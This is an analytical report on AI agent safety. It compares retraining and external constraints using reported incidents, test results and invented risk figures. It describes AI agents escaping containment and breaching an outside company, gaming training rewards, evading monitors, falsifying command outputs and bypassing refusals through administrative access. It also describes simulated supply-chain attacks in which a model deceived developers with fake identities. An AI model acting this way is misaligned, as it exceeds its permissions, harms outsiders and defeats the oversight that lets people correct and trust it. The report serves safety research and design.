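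If the explanation is right, repairing a training environment is a system fix that works by changing the operator. Anthropic had begun doing this before the incidents. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and put each one back only after someone had fixed it. Some human reviewers still dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

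### Restriction usually came first

In all four cases the developer first halted some of its activities. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it shut down the security test and cut the research environment's external connections. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the internal model and of other models derived from it. Anthropic paused outside security tests, some internal ones and its riskier training. It writes that its first priority was containment and monitoring.

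The obvious reason for this order is that OpenAI could block a test within hours, but couldn't design a sensible training fix until it knew why the agents had behaved as they did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, over the next month, the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence about how its models behaved.

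Developers did not always restrict their agents first and retrain them afterwards, though. Anthropic repaired its training months before its July incidents, and in February it undid some training altogether. During a training run for Mythos Preview, staff noticed signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. They went back to a copy of the weights from three days earlier, changed the training environments and continued from there. Unlike a hospital with a nurse, a developer can return a model to an earlier state, and it loses only the training done since, provided somebody notices the fault early enough.

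OpenAI withdrew the internal model involved in the breach and locked its weights in restricted storage. Withdrawing a model prevents it from causing more harm, even if the developer doesn't know what went wrong. But the conditions that produced it may produce another model with the same problem, so OpenAI still had to correct its training environments.

Early restrictions were often too narrow, like Waymo's flood restriction. After finding the compromised internal service on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and about 47 hours later agents had reached the internet again. After the breach, OpenAI initially denied all outgoing connections from the research environment, so nobody had to predict the agents' next route.

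The cases also show that external constraints don't always keep working when the model changes. The isolation around the long-running model had been enough for earlier models, which stopped trying when it blocked them, but it was no longer enough once OpenAI trained a model to keep trying. Software has undiscovered flaws, and a more capable or persistent agent is more likely to find them. A company therefore needs to retest its constraints whenever it adopts a stronger model or adds a tool.

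OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes offline training environments and a large effort by OpenAI to attack them with its strongest models. The findings include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. A developer is much better off finding such flaws this way than learning of them from another company, but the findings also suggest that even the rebuilt containment had gaps.

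### What the changes achieved

OpenAI tested its new safeguards on the long-running model by recreating a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model ran a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on a shared machine. The command timed out first, but that was luck, and the low severity rating gives too little weight to the harm it could have caused.

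The test also can't show how much the retraining helped. OpenAI had added a monitor and trained the model to remember instructions before restoring access, and it reports only that it has seen no serious evasion since. A company in a hurry to make an agent safe has good reason to make both changes at once, but outsiders then can't tell which one worked.

A more informative comparison came after the Hugging Face breach, when OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. The rate could be less than one-hundredth as high with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in its products as with the simpler instructions used in research. OpenAI did not retrain the model for this comparison, so the reduction came from the instructions and software. The effect is much larger than a low ranking for instructions would suggest. But the experiments were preliminary,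 they do not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software, and a model may follow instructions more carefully when it recognises a test. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when thousands of agents are running and one can pass its discoveries to the rest.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may conclude that whatever it reaches isn't real.

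Monitoring has the clearest record of improvement. In July, OpenAI took 12 days after the agents reached the internet to connect them with the breach of Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September the monitor flagged the model's escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system, it raised an alarm at the point about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach.

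The September case is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI didn't stage it. A constraint failed despite two months of work on containment, and a second safeguard limited the consequences. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is expensive but probably cheap compared with halting training for weeks.

Before the breach, both companies had monitored some of their agents but left gaps where the incidents happened. OpenAI had concentrated on staff who used agents for coding and on its most advanced training runs. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Both companies had the monitoring technology but had focused it where they expected trouble. They monitored the security tests less, even though they had deliberately removed other safeguards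 from those tests.

Monitoring also depends on records that an agent might try to falsify. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts in METR's data contained false outputs, because agents had experimented with disguising what their commands did. These tests were all small and easy to notice, and the investigators saw no agent alter the original records. OpenAI's report states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors receive. But even an accurate log of what the agent's computer returned can mislead an investigator if the agent has tampered with that computer.

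Nobody independent has yet verified that OpenAI's remedies work. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but their agreement excluded the company's safeguards and planned changes from the investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. METR acknowledges it knew that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

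Those terms are much weaker than the National Transportation Safety Board's when it investigates a Waymo crash. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. Investigators would examine what motivated the agent to misbehave and how its training and deployment produced that motive. Accident investigators do something similar when they look beyond the pilot.

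### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes a model's behaviour harder to predict, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for a nuclear reactor.

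The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring together. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the details:

- **Alignment training:** developers should check training tasks with both AI agents and people, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which training must stop.
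- **Containment:** developers should use models from the current training run to attack their own isolation, and every service the model could touch, then close the gaps they find.
- **Monitoring:** a live system should alert a person and pause a run automatically before it causes harm. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can edit them.

It makes sense to assess these safeguards in one document because a change to one can weaken another, and separate teams could miss this if each approved only its own safeguard. Penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to hide it, so the guidelines say that automatic scorers should not be given the model's written reasoning. Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments for a similar reason. Training a model to be more persistent can also make adequate containment inadequate, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

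The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not cover an agent like Replit's once a customer is using it. OpenAI's November statement covers both training and later use. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring, and it now thinks its most advanced models should train with no live internet access. Once people use the model for practical work, the model needs wider access, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on controls in the surrounding product. It still monitors most of that use, including all use of tools by its own staff.

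OpenAI has also built tools for stopping agents faster. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which it describes on its *Safety* news pages as a way to track and stop AI workloads. This appears to be the system OpenAI promised in its August report, which could find and halt tests across the whole company. Such a system would have made it easier to stop the security test in June, but someone would still have had to decide to use it.

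## When should developers retrain an agent, constrain it, or do both?

After an incident, OpenAI and Anthropic usually halted their agents first. But a halted agent does no work, so the developer soon has to decide which limits to keep and how much to rely on retraining.

### What the choice depends on

The choice depends mostly on how bad the harm is and whether anyone can undo it. If the company's agent deletes the wrong customer's record and staff can restore it within 30 days, the company can tolerate a few mistakes while the developer improves the agent. If the deletion destroys the only copy, the company can't tolerate even one. Retraining can make that mistake rarer, but it can't limit the loss the way a cap or removing a permission can.

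A constraint also needs a rule that software can check. Where no such rule exists, as with pauses that customers request only by email, the company has to rely on retraining.

A low average failure rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time in OpenAI's own automated tests. On 1,810 attacks chosen by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% against the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, a company whose agent reads strangers' emails should still assume that an attack will eventually work, and limit what the agent could do afterwards.

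Constraints can prevent an agent from doing useful work. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) use the term "safety tax" for whatever a developer gives up to make a system safe, and point out that a higher tax gives people more reason to skip the safety measure. For example, building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010 would prevent catastrophes, but hardly anyone would agree to it. By the same reasoning, a company should adopt every constraint that doesn't require it to give anything up, however well the developer has trained the agent.

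Finally, a permission is much easier to verify than a training fix, and tests of training are less informative when the model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that, at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

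The table applies these criteria to three jobs the company might give an agent.

| Job | Worst likely harm | Can software check the rule? | Likely attacker? | Cost of the constraint | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear out test data | Permanent loss of live orders | Yes | No | None | Take away the live password |
| Delete closed accounts | Loss of a paused account, recoverable for 30 days | Partly | Rarely | Some delay | Retrain, and cap deletions |
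| Answer customers' emails | A harmful message that nobody can recall | No | Yes | High, if a person reads every reply | Retrain, and limit which records the agent can open |

Developers have to keep an agent off a job when the harm is severe, nobody can write a rule against it, and nobody can verify the training well enough. Waymo did this when it took its cars off freeways.

### Who can retrain an agent

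| Who | Can they retrain the model? | What can they constrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes | Its own products and the service it sells |
| Company renting a closed model | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | Its own accounts, data and networks |
| Company running an open-weight model | Yes, if it has the skill and computing power | Its own accounts, data and networks |
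| Attacker running an open-weight model | Yes, including to remove safety training | Nothing that would stop them, since they control the computer |

Most companies that use agents are in the second row, so they have to report model faults to the supplier and hope for a fix.

The developer and the customer also know different things. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes traditional safety engineering as downstream, meaning that engineers assess a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly upstream, and considers what a model might do in any setting, such as evading human control. The developer has never seen the company's systems, and only the company knows that two of its databases have confusingly similar names. So the developer should fix faults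 that appear with many customers, and each customer should deal with hazards specific to its own systems.

OpenAI also does some of the constraining. It gives Astra a default policy on when to ask for the user's approval, and it monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools. A customer benefits from both without doing anything, but neither is specific to the customer's database.

Open weights weaken any safeguard that depends on training. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found the filtering effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". O'Brien and colleagues reported a more encouraging result, in which filtered language models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining.

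AISI also found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A bank therefore can't rely on OpenAI's training to protect it from AI-assisted attacks, because an attacker can retrain an open model that is only slightly weaker. The bank needs limits on its own systems, which the attacker doesn't control.

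### An example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. An agent causes 100 harmful actions a month. Retraining alone cuts them to 3, and a constraint alone cuts them to 5. If the two safeguards fail independently, the constraint misses 5% of the 3 actions that get past the retraining:

100 × 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15

That is about one harmful action every seven months. If the company could have only one safeguard, retraining would look slightly better. But suppose there is a probability *p* that the model's next release undoes the fix and returns the agent to 100 harmful actions a month. The expected number, meaning the average over many such releases, is then

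3 × (1 − *p*) + 100 × *p* = 3 + 97*p*

This is less than 5 only if *p* is below 2 ÷ 97, or about 2%. The release doesn't affect the constraint, which still stops 95% of the agent's attempts.

| Safeguard | Harmful actions a month if the fix lasts | Expected number if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Constraint alone | 5 | 5 |
| Retraining alone | 3 | 12.7 |
| Both, failing independently | 0.15 | 0.635 |

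With retraining alone, there would be about 3 harmful actions in a month nine times in ten, and about 100 one time in ten. The average is 12.7, but a company that judged the fix by a typical month would see about 3 and think it was doing well.

The risk also grows with each release. If *p* is only 2% per release and nobody retests the agent, the chance that the fix survives 12 releases is 0.98¹², or about 78%. The expected number of harmful actions after the twelfth release is then about 24 a month. A release can also weaken a fix without removing it. In Plaut's experiments, an average of 84% of a safety gain remained after later training. If 84% of the improvement remained here, the agent would cause about 18 harmful actions a month, far more than with the constraint alone.

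Retraining alone can again be better than the constraint if the developer tests for the old fault before every release. If those tests catch nine regressions in ten, a *p* of 10% becomes 1% in practice, and retraining alone gives about 4 harmful actions a month, fewer than with the constraint.

Staff widen permissions, so the constraint may not be permanent, although the example has so far assumed it is. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that somebody loosens it until it stops nothing. The constraint alone then leaves an expected 14.5 harmful actions a month, slightly more than retraining alone. With both safeguards, the expected number is about 1.8 if the two risks are independent. Having both therefore helps most when the company can't be sure that either will last.

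The second safeguard is worth having only if it prevents more damage than it costs. When the fix lasts, adding the constraint prevents 2.85 harmful actions a month (3 − 0.15). If it also blocks 300 useful tasks worth $10 each, it costs $3,000 a month, so the average harmful action must do more than about $1,050 of damage to justify it. A company that could lose its only copy of a year's orders should therefore use the constraint, while one whose staff can restore a deleted record for $100 should not. At a *p* of 10%, the constraint prevents about 12 harmful actions a month on average, and the break-even damage falls to about $250 per action.

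### When both safeguards miss the same failure

The figure of 0.15 depends on independence. The general formula is

harmful actions with both = 100 × chance that retraining misses × chance that the constraint misses what retraining missed

Suppose one of the 100 harmful actions is of a kind that gets past both safeguards. The retraining still misses 3 in total and the constraint still misses 5, and their other failures are unrelated. The number that gets past both is then

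1 + 99 × (2 ÷ 99) × (4 ÷ 99) ≈ 1.08

A single shared weakness has made the combination of retraining and the constraint about seven times worse, although each performs as well as before on its own. At worst, the constraint would miss all 3 actions that the retraining missed, so adding it would achieve nothing.

This can easily happen with the deletion agent. If the retraining and the database's rule both rely on the status field, both could miss the customer who asked for a pause by email. Cases that are hard to train for are often hard to write rules about too.

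Dung and Mai show how much can depend on whether safety techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that chance is 10%, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

They then examined seven techniques for aligning AI models, meaning methods of giving a model the aims its developers intend, against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are comparatively cheap to add to today's training: feedback from people, feedback from another AI, and training a strong model on a weaker one's judgements. All three could fail in the same five conditions:

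- the model's abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- the model learns early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims
- narrow training produces broad misconduct
- checking an answer is as hard as producing it
- the model applies its training in dangerous ways in new situations

A developer who combines these three techniques therefore gets less protection than the number of layers suggests. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI avoided the last condition. It is a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and it would probably be less capable than ordinary models.

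The researchers call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their reasoning, without measured failure rates. It leaves out monitoring and other controls around the model, though the researchers think these are promising additional layers because they work so differently. The analysis therefore supports combining retraining with an external constraint, but doesn't show how independent the two would be.

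In tests described in its system card, OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted how often something harmful happened. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user.

| Harmful outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
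|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data taken out without permission | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy removed 57% of Sol's harmful outcomes. The same reduction would have cut Astra's rate from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but the measured rate was 3.0%, so the benefits of the newer model and the policy overlapped heavily. This makes sense because OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, which the policy also requires. An instruction works through the model's weights, so it is unlikely to be an independent safeguard. A rule enforced by the bank, such as refusing payments to new recipients, would probably overlap less with the training.

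A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning isn't fully independent of training either. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in that reasoning and better at controlling what it writes there. This control increased during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. When testers told Astra to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If the same training changes both how the agent behaves and how much its reasoning reveals, one bad update could make misconduct more likely and harder to detect.

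### Whether limits can hold a more capable agent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that limiting what a highly capable AI can do is at best a temporary measure, and that safety would eventually have to come from the system's motives. One reason to doubt limits is that people maintain them. Dung and Mai note, in a passage that cites Bostrom, that even a chatbot with no tools might persuade someone to give it some if it were intelligent enough. In this report's terms, Bostrom's view favours retraining, or at least whatever training gives an agent good aims.

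The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite position in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. For instance, a phishing email may contain nothing wrong except a link to a malicious website, and the model asked to write the email isn't given the website's contents. Developers could stop the model from ever helping with phishing only by training it not to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as in software that scans incoming mail.

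The two positions concern different failures, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bostrom worried about what an AI would do for its own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about people who use a model to do harm. They think their argument applies "less strongly" to accidents and planted instructions, and they don't consider training useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and objects to blanket statements either way.

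Whether retraining helps seems to depend on whether the agent has the information it needs to act well. The model that writes a phishing email can't see the website, so training it to have better motives wouldn't help. An agent that goes outside its assigned task can usually see what the task was, so training might help a lot.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) tests whether models would attack outsiders to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Each model was told that earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. Other language models simulated every result, so nothing real was at risk, and AISI switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

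According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or posted from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

OpenAI's test had ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and added an easier but forbidden way to get the answer through a nearby system. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the forbidden system 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on this setup, although it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. So the training seems to have carried over to OpenAI's test but not to AISI's.

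Part of Astra's higher rate may reflect skill:

share of runs with a completed attack = share in which the model tries × share of those tries that succeed

If two models attempted attacks equally often, the more skilled one would complete more of them. But AISI found that Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity overall, so skill probably isn't the whole explanation. Either way, the outcome was worse with the more capable model, even though OpenAI considered it better aligned. This counts against relying on a model's motives alone, at least with present training methods.

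The same evaluation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on context. The system card, published almost four weeks before AISI's post, gives a lower figure for Astra in AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%). This fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%), with no retraining, when AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits. At that rate, there would still be about five attacks among the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July test, and because AISI's figure rests on only two attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.4%.

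Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra was right to ask, but nobody was there to answer. A developer could make the automatic answer "no" until a person replies, which would take very little work and would probably have stopped some of these attacks. AISI warns that Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so it may attack more or less often on a real network.

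A later AISI test gives some support to Bostrom's doubts about limits. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built with professional security advice and without deliberately including a way in. Each model had to gain control of the network's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while their predecessor, Sol, always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

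AISI had told the models to break in, so the test measured their ability to do it, not their inclination. No security staff were watching the network, some of its usual protections were off, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

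Some limits should also last longer than others. A network like Zero Energy has many services, and a flaw in any of them may let an attacker through. An agent on a computer with no outside connection has much less to attack, and it can't misuse a password that isn't stored there. As agents improve, companies should rely more on removing access and less on complicated software that controls it.

Retraining can also help constraints last, because an agent that stops at "access denied" won't look for a way round it. OpenAI tested how its models behave after a second model that reviews risky commands refuses one. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, where an error message or a content policy blocked the models, Sol looked for another route 64% of the time and Astra 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had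 finished training Astra.

In one case from OpenAI's simulation of its own staff's coding work, Astra had to add fake users to a test workspace. When the normal route refused access, it opened an administrative connection and added them directly to the database. Astra still had 34 serious flags of this kind across 54,218 tasks, down from 73 with Sol on the same tasks. Removing access to the administrative connection would have prevented the workaround in this case, whichever model was running.

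OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the main protection against this kind of harm and says there is "no substitute" for it. AISI's results suggest that, for now, alignment can't provide most of that protection by itself. If limits do weaken as agents grow more capable, that is a reason to work harder on training while the limits still hold, not to remove them early.

### Constraining first, then retraining, then relaxing the limits

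A developer can get the benefit of both safeguards by restricting the agent as soon as a fault appears, retraining it once someone understands the cause, and then loosening the restriction as evidence builds up that the fix works.

OpenAI did something similar inside the company with Astra, which had to pass alignment tests and then a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI also restarted its large paused training run on 28 August. It says it did so once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that it continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI thus replaced a complete halt with narrower constraints, which is reasonable when a halt is too expensive to continue but doesn't show that the agent has improved.

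A constraint that logs the actions it blocks can also provide the evidence for relaxing it. Before retraining, the constraint in the invented example would block about 95 harmful actions a month. If the retraining works, the log should show only about 3 a month. The developer can therefore measure the effect of retraining while the constraint keeps blocking these actions. If a later release undid the fix, the log would again show about three blocked actions a day, and someone would probably notice within a week.

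A month of records can give the developer good evidence of how often the retrained agent attempts harmful actions. If it were attempting 10 a month, the constraint would block 9.5 on average, and the chance of recording 3 or fewer blocked attempts would be about 1.5%, assuming the attempts were independent. But the log omits whatever gets past the constraint, and an agent that is refused may try another route that nobody records. The developer should therefore also check a sample of the work that the constraint allowed.

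The constraint has to let the agent do work close enough to the real job to show how it would perform there. If the company keeps its agent on invented accounts, it will learn little about how the agent handles real ones. It could instead let the agent choose real accounts to delete, hold each deletion for a day, and have staff check a sample. This takes some time, but it tests the agent on real accounts.

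Good results alone don't justify removing a constraint. In the example, removing it would raise harmful actions from 0.15 a month to 3, even with a fix that works well. The company should remove the constraint only if the useful work it gains outweighs the extra harm.

The company can also relax limits for one kind of action at a time. In OpenAI's workplace tests, the confirmation policy made little difference to Astra's overall rate of harm, but unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. A company with similar results might still require approval for purchases but require it less often for routine messages, so that approvers have fewer requests to read. It would need its own figures first, because some of the small differences in OpenAI's results could be due to chance.

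For the worst harms, no realistic number of clean tests can justify removing a limit. Ordinary work also provides little evidence of how the agent would handle attackers, who may not have tried yet. The company would have to pay people to attack the agent before relaxing any limit that protects against attackers.

If a company loosens a limit because an agent has performed well, the looser limit should apply only to that version of the agent. When the supplier releases new weights, the company can go back to the tighter limit until the new version's performance in the log is as good as the old one's.
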